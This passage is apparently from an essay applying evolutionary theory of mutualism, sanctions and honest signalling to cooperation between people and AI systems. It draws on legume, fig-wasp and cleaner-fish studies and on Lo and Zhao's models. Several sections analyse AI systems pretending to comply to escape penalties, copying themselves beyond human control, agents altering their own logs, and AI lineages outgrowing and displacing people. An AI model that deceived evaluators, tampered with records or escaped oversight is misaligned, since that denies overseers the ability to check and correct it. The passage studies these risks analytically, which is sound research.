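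Movement between teams makes cooperation harder, because defectors can spread from one team to the next. Nowak accounts for this by increasing the right-hand side of the condition by the average number of newcomers a team accepts during its lifetime. The 40 small teams would no longer meet the condition if they accepted more than 1.5 newcomers each on average.

Companies can avoid much of this problem by copying successful teams as a whole. Agents then gain nothing by outdoing their teammates, because only teams compete. A company that instead copies the highest-scoring individual from each team rewards agents that claim credit and withhold help. The way a company measures performance could therefore matter as much as the model it buys.

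Teamwork can still harm outsiders. Sales agents that share useful leads may also share tricks for misleading customers, and both count as benefits to the team under the condition. Hendrycks makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops. His argument that AI systems might do better without human teammates is a fair account of who joins the team. But people can also influence a team from outside, as customers or owners, and if they can tell good service from bad, teams that serve them well will outgrow those that don't.

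### Where the mechanisms favour AI over people

Hendrycks's claim is strongest for copies of the same model, which are as closely related as possible and may also work in the same team, and much weaker for AI systems in general. Two agents from rival companies that meet once, with no record of each other's behaviour, have no more reason to cooperate than two strangers, and one of them may have a far more valuable relationship with its owner. Except for kin selection, the mechanisms depend on how the parties interact, not on whether they are made of the same material.

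His argument about reciprocity assumes that highly capable systems would gain little from people. Under the condition wb > c, if the benefit that people provide, b, falls from 3 to 1.1 while the cost of helping, c, stays at 1, w must exceed 0.91 instead of 0.33. If the benefit falls below 1, helping is not worthwhile however long the relationship lasts.

But greater capability alone doesn't reduce an AI system's benefit from cooperating with people that much. People may be useless as assistants to a superhuman AI accountant and still control its electricity, its computers and whether it is copied. Hendrycks observes that AI systems could outperform people, and concludes too quickly that people would have nothing to offer them.

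Greater capability could also lower the cost of helping. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, a benefit of 0.3 keeps the benefit-to-cost ratio at 3. But if the benefit falls to zero, so does the ratio, even when the cost is low. Hendrycks's comparison with ravens fits that case. People could easily feed ravens but seldom do, because ravens offer them almost nothing in return. If AI systems could obtain power and hardware and copy themselves without human permission, direct reciprocity would give them no reason to help people. Their only remaining reason might be to gain a reputation for treating people well.

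## Partner choice and sanctions between unequal partners

Tit-for-tat works because each player can return the other's cooperation or defection. Many partnerships in nature are less equal. If gut bacteria divide once a day, about 29,000 generations pass in an eighty-year human life, so the bacteria have far more chances to evolve ways to cheat than their host has to evolve a defence. People would face a similar disadvantage with AI systems that produce a new generation in minutes. Yet partnerships between large hosts and small guests that reproduce much faster are old and common.

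In some models of mutualism, the slower-evolving side ends up with the larger share of the benefits because the faster side adapts to the slower side's demands. Theorists call this the Red King effect, and use "Red Queen effect" for cases where the faster side gets the larger share. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* states that in almost all well-documented mutualisms, the host and its guests have very unequal stakes, which in principle lets the host set the rules.

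Biologists usually explain such partnerships by three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partner choice | One party compares possible partners and deals with the better ones | A firm tries five assistants and subscribes to one |
| Sanction | One party imposes a cost on a partner that fails to cooperate | The firm stops paying for an agent that fakes its results |
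| Partner fidelity feedback | The partners stay together long enough that helping one helps the other | An agent runs one small shop, whose profits pay for the agent's computing |

### Choosing among applicants

In *Biological markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) explain partner choice with an invented snake and bird. The "boa constructor" builds a nest in the desert and guards it against predators. The "shadowbird" lays her own eggs in the same nest and shades both clutches with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird can lay six eggs if she grows no tail, five if she grows a short one and three if she grows a long one.

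If only one bird applies, the snake does best to accept her however long or short her tail is, since four eggs are better than two. Birds therefore evolve short tails. But if two birds apply for one place, the snake can take the one with the longer tail, or either one if their tails are the same length. The table shows how many eggs a bird can expect, minus the eggs she loses by having her tail.

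| | Other bird has a short tail | Other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | 2 | −1 |
| **Long tail** | 3 | 0 |

Each bird does better with a long tail whichever tail the other has, so both grow long tails and get 0, although they would get 2 each with short tails. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the snake benefits from it. Customers of competing AI agents benefit in the same way, getting better service as long as the agents don't agree to limit competition.

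Scorpionflies behave much as the model predicts. Males offer females dead insects in exchange for mating, and larger insects are more dangerous to catch. Females refuse males with small gifts when many males are offering, but accept any gift when few are.

Partner choice encourages effort only if partners are easy to compare. When comparison is hard, Noë and Hammerstein find a second stable outcome, in which the choosing side accepts any partner and the other side makes little effort. This can last even when there are many applicants. A company that can run the same job through several assistants in an afternoon can easily compare them and choose the best. A company that has built its records and routines around one assistant may need months to switch, and should expect little effort from it.

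The model also assumes that a partner can't lower the quality of its offer once the deal is done, and that nobody can take what they want by force. The first assumption is reasonable for a bird, who can't shrink her tail after pairing up, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant with a worse one overnight. Customers who choose well at the start therefore still need a way to respond if the service gets worse.

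### Punishing partners that don't deliver

Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings on their roots, known as nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they convert it from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use for their own growth. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains that a strain can gain by cheating because plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, and one plant usually houses several strains. A strain that fixes no nitrogen can therefore live off a plant that other strains keep healthy.

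In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how soybeans respond to such a strain. They created cheats by replacing the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen, leaving only a trace of nitrogen. They estimated that this would cut fixation to about 1% of normal. All the bacteria belonged to one normally helpful strain, so genetic differences couldn't explain the result. The team treated whole plants, half of a plant's root system, or single nodules.

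Bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. In twelve plants with divided roots, nodules in normal air held more bacteria than nodules in argon, where the bacteria couldn't fix nitrogen. The same plant fed both sides, so its general health can't explain the difference. The deprived bacteria didn't run short of nitrogen themselves, either. The team estimated that even 1% of normal fixation would have let them quadruple their numbers in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment. The more likely cause was a lack of oxygen, since oxygen levels inside the deprived nodules fell within two days.

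If a sanction halves a cheat's reproduction, cheating is worthwhile only when it would more than double reproduction without the sanction. Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006), in *Measured sanctions*, found that soybeans also vary the severity of their sanctions, punishing bacteria that fix somewhat less nitrogen more lightly than those that fix much less.

Fig trees depend on tiny wasps that crawl inside the fig, pollinate its flowers and lay eggs in some of them. *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (Jandér and Herre, 2010) studied six pairs of tree and wasp species by introducing wasps with or without pollen into unpollinated figs. In species whose wasps actively collect and deposit pollen, the trees often dropped figs that received none, which killed the young wasps inside. In species whose wasps carry pollen without effort, and so save no effort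 by arriving without it, the trees did not impose this penalty.

These sanctions fall on the fig as a whole, so a wasp that carries no pollen escapes them if it shares a fig with one that does. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, put two wasps into each fig and used DNA to work out which mother had produced which offspring. In the 28 figs that received one wasp with pollen and one without, the wasps without pollen produced about half the offspring, and their young were no smaller. They also had more young than wasps that shared a fig with another pollen-free wasp.

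### Partners that can both walk away

A soybean has great power over bacteria enclosed in its nodules, but plants have less power over mycorrhizal fungi, which grow through the soil and supply roots with phosphorus in exchange for carbon. Newswise's *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi* describes a 2011 experiment in which Kiers, Heike Bücking and others grew barrel clover with three species of these fungi, and also used carrot roots in Petri dishes. The plants gave more carbon to the fungi that supplied them best, and the fungi delivered more phosphorus to the roots that gave them more carbon.

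The plants did this even when the fungi grew mixed together. But Jandér and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with a plant from the onion family found such favouritism only when the fungi were clearly separated. They also note that both experiments used fungi of different species, so it is hard to tell how much of a fungus's success came from the plant's preference rather than the fungus's own competitive ability. The soybean experiment avoided this problem by using one strain throughout.

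Discover's *The world’s biggest market and it’s underground* attributes the difference between bacteria and fungi to whether they have other partners to choose from. Rhizobia, the bacteria in a plant's root nodules, can't retaliate against the plant. A fungus partners with many roots and a root with many fungi, so either can end the arrangement.

Reef fish also rely on the threat of leaving. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but sometimes bite healthy tissue instead. The client can swim off, and *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* notes that clients recognise and avoid cleaners that cheat. Experimenters have got cleaners to eat a food they like less by threatening to remove all the food. But a client's threat to leave is weak if another client is already waiting.

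Clients get better service from cleaner fish that work in pairs, according to research that Jandér and colleagues review. This is surprising, because when one cleaner bites a client, the client leaves and both lose a meal, even though only one cheated. The male in the pair often punishes the female when she cheats. AI agents that would lose a contract together might likewise have reason to police one another, if their client notices bad service.

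### A leash on gut microbes

The human gut contains so many species of microbe that the body could hardly deal with each one separately. Foster, Schluter and colleagues, in *The Evolution of the Host Microbiome as an Ecosystem on a Leash*, argue that selection among the microbes alone won't make them helpful, because the traits that help a species survive against the others need not help the host. But the host is under strong selection to favour microbes that benefit it, which they call a leash.

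Microbes can benefit from helping their host because they need it alive. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* includes this feedback in a mathematical model and makes it depend on how closely related the microbes are. The benefits of a healthy host return to the lineage that helped it if the microbes are close relatives, but otherwise go mostly to competitors.

The same dilution would affect AI agents. Suppose an agent can do extra work that costs its lineage 1 and leads the company it works for to spend 5 more on AI. If the company uses only that lineage, the lineage gains 4 overall. If a hundred unrelated lineages share the spending equally, the agent's lineage gets back only 0.05, a net loss of 0.95. All hundred depend on the company's success, but none gains by contributing to it unless the company can direct rewards to those that do.

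### Why cheats persist

Ineffective rhizobia are common in some soils, even though cheats should be rare if hosts punish them effectively. *The Hole Truth*, a 2024 paper on bumblebees that take nectar without pollinating, observes that partners that fail to reciprocate are everywhere in nature, but that there are relatively few convincing examples of effective sanctions.

Some experiments haven't found sanctions even in legumes. *Stabilizing mechanisms in a legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2009) concluded that plants recognised beneficial strains early on by their signals, and found no sign that they later rewarded good nodules with more growth. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* cites studies of soybean and barrel clover in which bacteria with a mutation that stops nitrogen fixation did not always reproduce less inside the nodule. The argon treatment halved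 the cheats' success, but that result does not hold in general.

Cheating rhizobia may also persist because they can escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with cooperative strains, much as a pollen-free wasp can by sharing a fig with pollen-carrying wasps. Jandér and colleagues report that between 7% and 74% of nodules in laboratory studies contained more than one strain. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* adds that mixed nodules are common in wild lupines, and that soybeans only partly sanctioned nodules that fixed nitrogen at intermediate rates.

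As a rough calculation, suppose a cheat saves enough energy to reproduce 30% faster than a helpful bacterium, a sanction halves its reproduction, and cheats that share a nodule with a helpful strain escape the sanction completely. If no cheats share, a cheat leaves 65% as many descendants as a helpful bacterium. If more than about 54% of cheats share, cheats leave more on average. But as cheats become more common, they increasingly share nodules with one another and lose their protection, so the two may persist together.

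Two fig species in Panama fit this pattern. In one, 24% of wasps have a fig to themselves, and 0.3% carry no pollen. In the other, 7% have a fig to themselves, and 5% carry no pollen. The second species also has weaker sanctions, so shared figs may not be the only reason more of its wasps carry no pollen.

Researchers found that cooperation by rhizobia had broken down repeatedly in a wild legume. Even so, Yoder (2020), in *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant*, notes that a strong majority of the strains closely associated with the plant still cooperate. A plant can tolerate some useless nodules. People could likewise tolerate a few lazy AI agents, but not a few that could cause a catastrophe.

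A team of AI agents is much like a mixed nodule. If five agents prepare a company's accounts and the company sees only the result, an agent that skips its checks can stay in use as long as the others catch its errors. Unlike the plant, the company can log what each agent does, but an agent with access to the log may be able to alter it.

### Punishment or ordinary self-interest?

*Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (2010), by the economist Glen Weyl and three biologists, including Frederickson, challenged the idea that hosts have evolved to punish at all. Their model drew on the theory of employment contracts, which deals with when an employer needs to threaten a worker and when the worker's own interests are enough. In the model, punishment that also harmed the host was unlikely to evolve from scratch. They concluded that published data on legumes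 and on yuccas, which depend on moths for pollination, fit partner fidelity feedback better than host sanctions.

On their account, plants withdraw resources from any part that doesn't repay them, whether the cause is shade, damage or a cheating partner. Harvard Gazette's *I’ll get mine, Jack* (2010) compares the cheat to infertile soil. The cheat is still harmed, but as a by-product of how the plant allocates its resources.

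Kiers and other biologists replied that hosts often deal with many guests at once, and that sanctions are an efficient way to distribute resources, with the guests' losses as a side effect. Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Kiers et al*, agreed with both points, so part of the dispute was about words. A plant consists of separate nodules, roots and flowers, so it can cut off one guest without harming the rest. Weyl and colleagues call this partner fidelity feedback, and reserve "sanction" for a response that evolved to punish misbehaviour. Both accounts predict that cheats lose fitness, so showing that they do can't decide between the two.

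Weyl and colleagues propose checking what happens to bacteria that supply nitrogen when the plant no longer needs it. If plants are only managing their resources, they should also shut down these bacteria's nodules when the soil already supplies enough nitrogen, and Weyl and colleagues say that they do. But Kiers's team had noted that nodules normally let in more oxygen when nitrogen is scarce, whereas the argon treatment made them let in less. They took this as a specific response to bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen.

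A more recent experiment partly supports both sides. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* compared mutant bacteria that can't fix nitrogen, normal bacteria in argon, and normal bacteria on heavily fertilised plants. All three treatments changed the nodules in ways that suggested sanctions, as Weyl and colleagues would expect for the fertilised plants. But the nodules also showed signs of the plant's defences against disease, so the plant seems to do more than cut the food supply. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* suggests that a mechanism's label depends partly on the level one looks at. A yucca that drops an overexploited flower is choosing among its flowers, while the flower and the moth larvae inside it share the same fate.

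The host's reason for withdrawing support doesn't affect how cheats spread, but it helps predict which cheats will escape. A company that cancels unprofitable software behaves like Weyl's plant. It will drop an agent whose dishonesty loses money, even if it has no wish to punish, and keep one whose dishonesty makes money at the expense of outsiders. Stopping the second kind takes someone, such as a regulator, who is willing to punish it even when doing so leaves them worse off.

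### What gives the host its power

A soybean can starve the bacteria in its nodules because it controls something they need and can't get elsewhere. People control the electricity, chips and money that AI systems run on, but they don't act as one host. If an assistant has 10,000 equal customers and one leaves, its lineage loses 0.01% of its business. That makes the assistant more like a fungus with many roots to choose from, or a cleaner fish with a queue of clients. A developer that holds the only copy of the weights is in the soybean's position because it can withdraw them from everyone at once, but nobody can do that once the weights are public.

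The host must also be able to tell good partners from bad. A plant uses the nitrogen itself, so bacteria can't meet its needs with a false report. People can judge some AI work just as directly, for example by checking whether a program runs or crashes. But they often have to rely on an agent's own account of its work, or on results that take years to appear. Even plants may be open to manipulation, because some rhizobia might alter the host's chemistry and so get more food than their work deserves. *Managing Friends and Foes* also reports that sanctions in mixed nodules trade off with the plant's defence against its enemies. Similarly, a security team busy with outside attackers has less time to audit its own agents.

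Sometimes a partner's ignorance secures its cooperation instead. *Biological trade and markets* describes lazuli buntings, songbirds in which an established male lets a younger one settle next to him. Both males mate with the younger male's partner. The younger male can't tell which chicks are his, so he helps to raise them all. Unpredictable checks on AI agents rely on the same kind of ignorance, because an agent can't tell which of its actions will be checked.

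Finally, a host needs other partners to choose from. A snake with only one applicant has to accept a short tail, and a company that has dismissed its accountants may have to accept poor work from its accounting agent. Many suppliers aren't enough if they all build on the same model, because a customer who leaves one will find the same faults in the next.

The guest can also benefit from having alternatives. Ants protect aphids and other sap-sucking insects from predators and drink the sugary waste they produce. Noë and Hammerstein cite a 1954 experiment in which a researcher offered ants a better source of sugar. The ants began eating the insects they had been tending, even though the insects were as productive as before.

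Hendrycks similarly doubts that people will still have much to offer AI systems once those systems can do their work. He contrasts this with corals, which shelter algae in their tissues and live largely on the sugar that the algae make from sunlight, so each side supplies something the other needs. Even that partnership can fail quickly. When the sea gets too warm, corals lose their algae, turn white and may starve. A long record of cooperation between people and AI would therefore be weak evidence that it will continue after conditions change.

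Restrictions on movement, as well as usefulness, can keep a partner in place. Ants carry some aphids between the ants' nest and the plants the aphids feed on, and may even stop them from growing wings. An aphid without wings can't look for better protectors. Restrictions on AI systems copying themselves or renting their own computers serve the same purpose, and they don't depend on people being good at anything the AI needs done. But they have to be in place before the system can get around them.

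## Whether human support can keep AI systems helpful as they grow independent

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to maintain them. Dependence seems to work this way between soybeans and their bacteria, but only because the plant cuts off bacteria that are useless to it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to find when human support would favour helpful AI, and what happens once AI systems can manage without it.

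### Two populations and a shared risk

The AI population in the model is made up of instances, each of which is one copy of a system running on a fixed amount of computing power. Instances of the same lineage share weights or a training recipe. In a normal generation, which lasts three months to a year, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making m new copies. A helpful instance, which the paper calls "aligned", spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, so it makes only m(1 − c) copies.

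Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown, hits every instance of a lineage at once. Most instances then depend on someone to restore them. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. At s = 1 their targeting is perfect, and at s = 0.5 they can't or don't distinguish between the two. Human restoration gives an instance H copies in the next generation, and the lineage's own recovery systems give every instance a further A copies.

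If a share f of the lineage is helpful and shocks occur with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

**G(f) = p ln[fsH + (1 − f)(1 − s)H + A] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]**

The first term covers shocks and the second covers normal generations. The equation averages logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that doubles nineteen times and then loses every copy ends up with nothing, even though its average growth per generation was high.

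Suppose that a shock hits one generation in twenty, helping takes 10% of earnings, m is 2, H is 1 and the lineage can't restore itself. The table shows what a single instance grows into after nineteen normal generations and one shock.

| Helpful share of the lineage | Growth in a normal generation | Final size, perfect targeting | Final size, 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.0 | 0 | 157,300 |
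| Half | × 1.9 | 98,900 | 98,900 |
| All | × 1.8 | 70,800 | 49,600 |

If people can perfectly identify which instances are helpful, they restore none of the self-directed lineage, and it dies out at the shock. The fully helpful lineage loses nothing in the shock but grows more slowly in all the other generations. The mixed lineage does best, much as an investor may do best by insuring only part of a portfolio. If people are only 70% accurate, they mistakenly restore three in ten self-directed instances, and the self-directed lineage outgrows the others.

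The best share of helpful instances, when it lies between 0 and 1, is:

**f̂ = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)**

The term p/c is the value of helpfulness as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and helping requires little sacrifice. The next term subtracts the effect of support that reaches self-directed instances anyway, and the last subtracts the effect of self-restoration. In the example, the best share is 50% with perfect targeting, 38% with 90% accuracy and 18% with 80%.

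Selection favours no helpfulness if people target their support with 74% accuracy or less, even when the lineage can't restore itself. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no helpfulness if the lineage's own capacity to recover, A, reaches 53% of the human capacity to restore it, H. Both limits are stricter when shocks are rarer. With one shock in fifty generations, accuracy must exceed 86%, and A must stay below about 20% of H.

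People can also reward helpful instances in normal generations. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal earnings, selection favours complete helpfulness once (2s − 1)B is at least c. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule. In the example, the reward must be at least 10% of earnings if targeting is perfect and 25% if it is 70% accurate.

### Why general prosperity isn't enough

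When AI systems make people more prosperous, people buy more computers, but this benefits every lineage, not just the helpful ones. Suppose that one lineage's services make people richer, and m rises from 2 to 3 for everyone. The helpful lineage now grows by a factor of 2.7 in a normal generation and its self-directed rival by a factor of 3, so the helpful lineage still grows to a size 10% smaller than it would at the rival's rate. After twenty such generations, the ratio of its size to the rival's has fallen to about 12% of its original value, even though both have grown enormously.

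So if people give helpful instances no extra support (s = 0.5), the best share of helpful instances is zero, however much the AI population as a whole depends on people.

### How the arrangement decays

Lo and Zhao describe three ways in which helpfulness can stop paying, none of which requires an AI system to turn against people.

**AI invests in its own recovery.** A lineage might spend money on backup systems instead of services to people. In the example with perfect targeting, each unit of earnings spent on helping buys ten units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on backups buys nine, selection still favours helping, but if it buys eleven, the best helpful share drops from half to zero. The lineage still spends 5% of its earnings on protection, but that money no longer benefits people. People might see little change in its behaviour until backups became the better investment.

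**A growing AI population dilutes human support.** Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances, and the lineage's own capacity starts at 5% of theirs. The best helpful share is then 45%. If the AI population grows tenfold, each instance can expect a tenth as much human support, and the best share falls to 2.5%. It reaches zero soon afterwards, even if the lineage's technology doesn't improve. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human support, as it can here. Otherwise, shocks may shrink the AI population enough for helpfulness to become advantageous again. Dilution is plausible if the scarce resource is hardware or an inspector's time. It matters less if restoration means a software patch, which, as Lo and Zhao note, can serve every instance at once.

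**People leave careful evaluation to others.** Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check may benefit just as much from the results. If careful evaluators are always right and everyone else guesses, more than 49% of people must evaluate carefully for selection to favour any helpfulness in the example. In the model, the effort of evaluating leaves careful evaluators with fewer descendants, and they die out if they gain nothing extra from evaluating. If they do gain something extra, careful evaluation can persist once enough people do it.

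Inherited differences in diligence would take many human generations to matter, but the same problem could arise within a few years among companies. A firm that pays for thorough audits has higher costs than rivals that copy its choice of supplier. A tax-funded regulator would avoid this, because no firm could save money by leaving the checking to others.

### Helpful enough for people to survive?

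Selection might favour some helpfulness, but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao model the growth rate of the human population as:

**g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]**

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of helpful activity, and d is the harm of self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, the helpful share of all activity must exceed d/(b + d), which is one third if helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

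In the earlier example, 80% accuracy leads to a helpful share of 18%. Helpfulness survives, but the human population eventually dies out if AI can outgrow it without human support. For that share to reach a third, people would have to be at least 87% accurate instead of 74%. With perfect targeting, the lineage's own recovery capacity would have to stay below 18% of people's instead of 53%.

If AI depends completely on human support, people have some protection even when AI isn't helpful enough. When AI can't restore itself and human support shrinks with the human population, each shock hits AI harder as people decline. The AI population then collapses, which gives people a chance to recover. But once AI can restore itself well enough to grow alone, the outcome can depend on luck. People won the race in 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions. In one simulation that people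 won, five shocks struck in the first human generation, compared with only one in a simulation they lost. The five shocks held back AI while the human population grew and its support became more valuable.

To see how demanding these conditions are overall, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. Nobody knows the true values, so this figure isn't a forecast. The share rose to 36% when people also rewarded helpful systems with 20% of normal earnings. No single change to the other ranges improved it as much, so steady rewards for good service may matter more than the promise of rescue.

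### When harsh penalties reward pretence

People can also restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. In the model, a system judged self-directed loses a fraction of its copies, and evaluators misjudge 10% of compliant systems and 10% of self-directed ones. A system that complies makes 10% fewer copies, one that pretends to comply makes 15% fewer, and one that copies itself beyond human control makes 20% fewer. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, as a fraction of m.

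| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliance does best when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties hurt compliant systems that evaluators misjudge, but not systems that successfully pretend to comply. No penalty would be too harsh if evaluators made half as many mistakes, or if the disadvantage of pretending exceeded 19%.

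This upper limit assumes that pretenders always succeed. If evaluators caught 10% of pretenders and wrongly penalised 10% of compliant systems, harsher penalties would hurt both equally, and compliance would always beat pretence because it takes less effort. The danger is greatest when pretenders can produce what an evaluator looks for more reliably than honest systems do.

Control that works may also have only a temporary effect. If people stop restricting AI and stop favouring helpful systems, and helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage in each AI generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value over fifty AI generations, which could pass in one human generation. When people continue to favour helpfulness somewhat, the decline can be slow enough to mislead them. In one set of simulations, the average helpful share stayed at 87% or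 more during the first human generation after controls ended, even in a case where it was heading for 20%.

### How realistic is the model?

The advantage of a mixed lineage depends on its instances acting independently. Copies with the same weights and similar prompts may well make the same choice. Lo and Zhao also examine the extreme case where they always do. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the figures in the example, people would need to be at least 88% accurate instead of 74%, and the lineage's own capacity could be at most 16% of theirs instead of 53%.

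The shocks are also hard to match to real events. An outage may stop an AI system for a day, but its developer usually has backups of the weights. The model fits better when restoration means deciding whether to bring back a system that people have withdrawn, or giving it new hardware. Lo and Zhao say they lack a record of comparable failures to estimate how often they occur. If such a shock came only once in a hundred generations, insurance alone could support a helpful share of at most 10% in the example.

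A more basic simplification is the assumption that the people who decide which systems to restore reward systems that benefit humanity as a whole. A company would instead restore whichever systems are profitable, so its targeting could be very accurate by its own standards and still favour systems that harm everyone else.

### Choosing between a task and a rule

Lo and Zhao's companion paper with the legal scholar Thomas Brennan, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), studies a narrower choice, between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and only instances that made the rewarded choice leave copies. An instance that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The paper shows that the lineage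 grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

Like the helpful share in the previous model, this result depends on a shared risk. If the environment rewarded each copy independently, the lineage would do best by always choosing the task. Even when matching has an advantage, the lineage grows fastest if no copy breaks a rule that people never reward breaking.

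Brennan and colleagues compare several ways for an agent to balance its task against a rule. An agent that gives the two fixed weights can usually be tempted to break the rule by a large enough payoff. An agent that learns from how often people reward each choice avoids this, but later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo what it has learned. After 100 lessons in following a rule, a learner that remembers everything needs 100 contrary lessons before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but its first violation is likely after only 12. With 1,000 lessons, the figures are 1,000 and 37. More training in the rule therefore delays a general breakdown far more than the first violation, so a system that still mostly follows the rule can have its deployment ended by a single violation.

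Experiments with small neural networks partly support this. The networks learned to predict which choice people would reward, then trained in an environment that rewarded only the task. Networks that kept revisiting their whole training history broke strict rules about 12% of the time after 21 new lessons per situation, compared with more than 97% after three or four lessons for networks that trained only on the latest example. But networks that learned from rewards for their own actions moved towards always making whichever choice was rewarded more often, rather than dividing their choices in proportion to the rewards. Developers use this general kind of reinforcement learning on language models, so the predicted mixture may not appear in real agents.

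A built-in ban would prevent violations. But in the model, if people sometimes reward the banned action, a lineage with the ban dies out, because all its copies refuse and none reproduces. This usually overstates the danger of a mistaken ban. An assistant that wrongly refuses one legitimate request may annoy a customer, but its whole lineage is unlikely to disappear.

### Reproducing as one unit

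In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI reproduce separately, so people have to direct rewards to the right lineages. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that the two might instead come to reproduce together. They cite as a precedent the ancient merger of two microbes, which produced the complex cells of plants and animals. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises one possible division of labour, in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

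Heavy dependence on AI wouldn't be enough to create such a unit. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as wholes. Today's language models can change the conditions under which people live and have children without meeting this requirement. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple arrangement that would meet it, in which each child receives an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. This wouldn't require any change to human genes.

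Shared inheritance would prevent benefits from going to rivals. If an AI lineage could spread only through the children of the family it served, helping that family have children would directly increase the lineage's fitness, and nobody would need to evaluate it. But selection would favour systems that increased the number of children, whether or not they made the family happier, and might also favour harming other families. The arrangement would also need strict enforcement, because an AI system that could copy itself into a neighbour's device within a month would spread much faster than one that waited a human generation to be inherited.

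Businesses may offer a quicker route than families. Companies compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making were stored in an AI system that could be copied to a new site and recruit new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that reproduced most reliably, and companies would probably hire and keep employees who complied with the system.

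Hochberg considers such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier ones led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the parts usually lost their independence. For example, one of the microbes that formed the complex cell became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined unit would favour whichever part was best placed to control it.

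## Honest signals and deception between competing agents

Human support can favour helpful AI only if people can tell which systems are helpful. But nobody can predict how a system will behave by looking at its billions of weights. People and other AI agents therefore rely on signals, such as an agent's description of its own abilities, its customer ratings or its score on a test. An honest signal stays reliable because faking it is impossible or leaves the faker no better off.

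Signals need no safeguard against deception when both sides want the same thing. Two agents that repair the same program, for example, gain nothing by misreporting which files they have changed. Economists call messages that take no effort or resources to send "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative as long as the sender and receiver have similar preferences, as Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) recount in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. A seller on commission and a buyer who wants the best product have different preferences, so the seller's praise gives the buyer little information.

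Some signals are impossible to fake. A tiger that scratches a tree as high as it can reach reveals its size, because a smaller tiger can't reach as high. Biologists call this an index signal. A chess program can show its strength in the same way, by winning games. But proof of an ability doesn't show how an agent will use it. An agent that quickly finds security flaws could help fix them or exploit them.

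Punishment can also keep signals honest. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes an experiment on cooperative fish that signal to one another with a facial stripe. The researchers altered the stripes to no longer match the fish's condition. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents that have no memory and don't value truth, but punish anyone who deceives them. In the model, signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough; otherwise some deception persists. But punishment works only if someone notices the lie, and the buyer of an AI service may not discover one for months.

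### From handicaps to trade-offs

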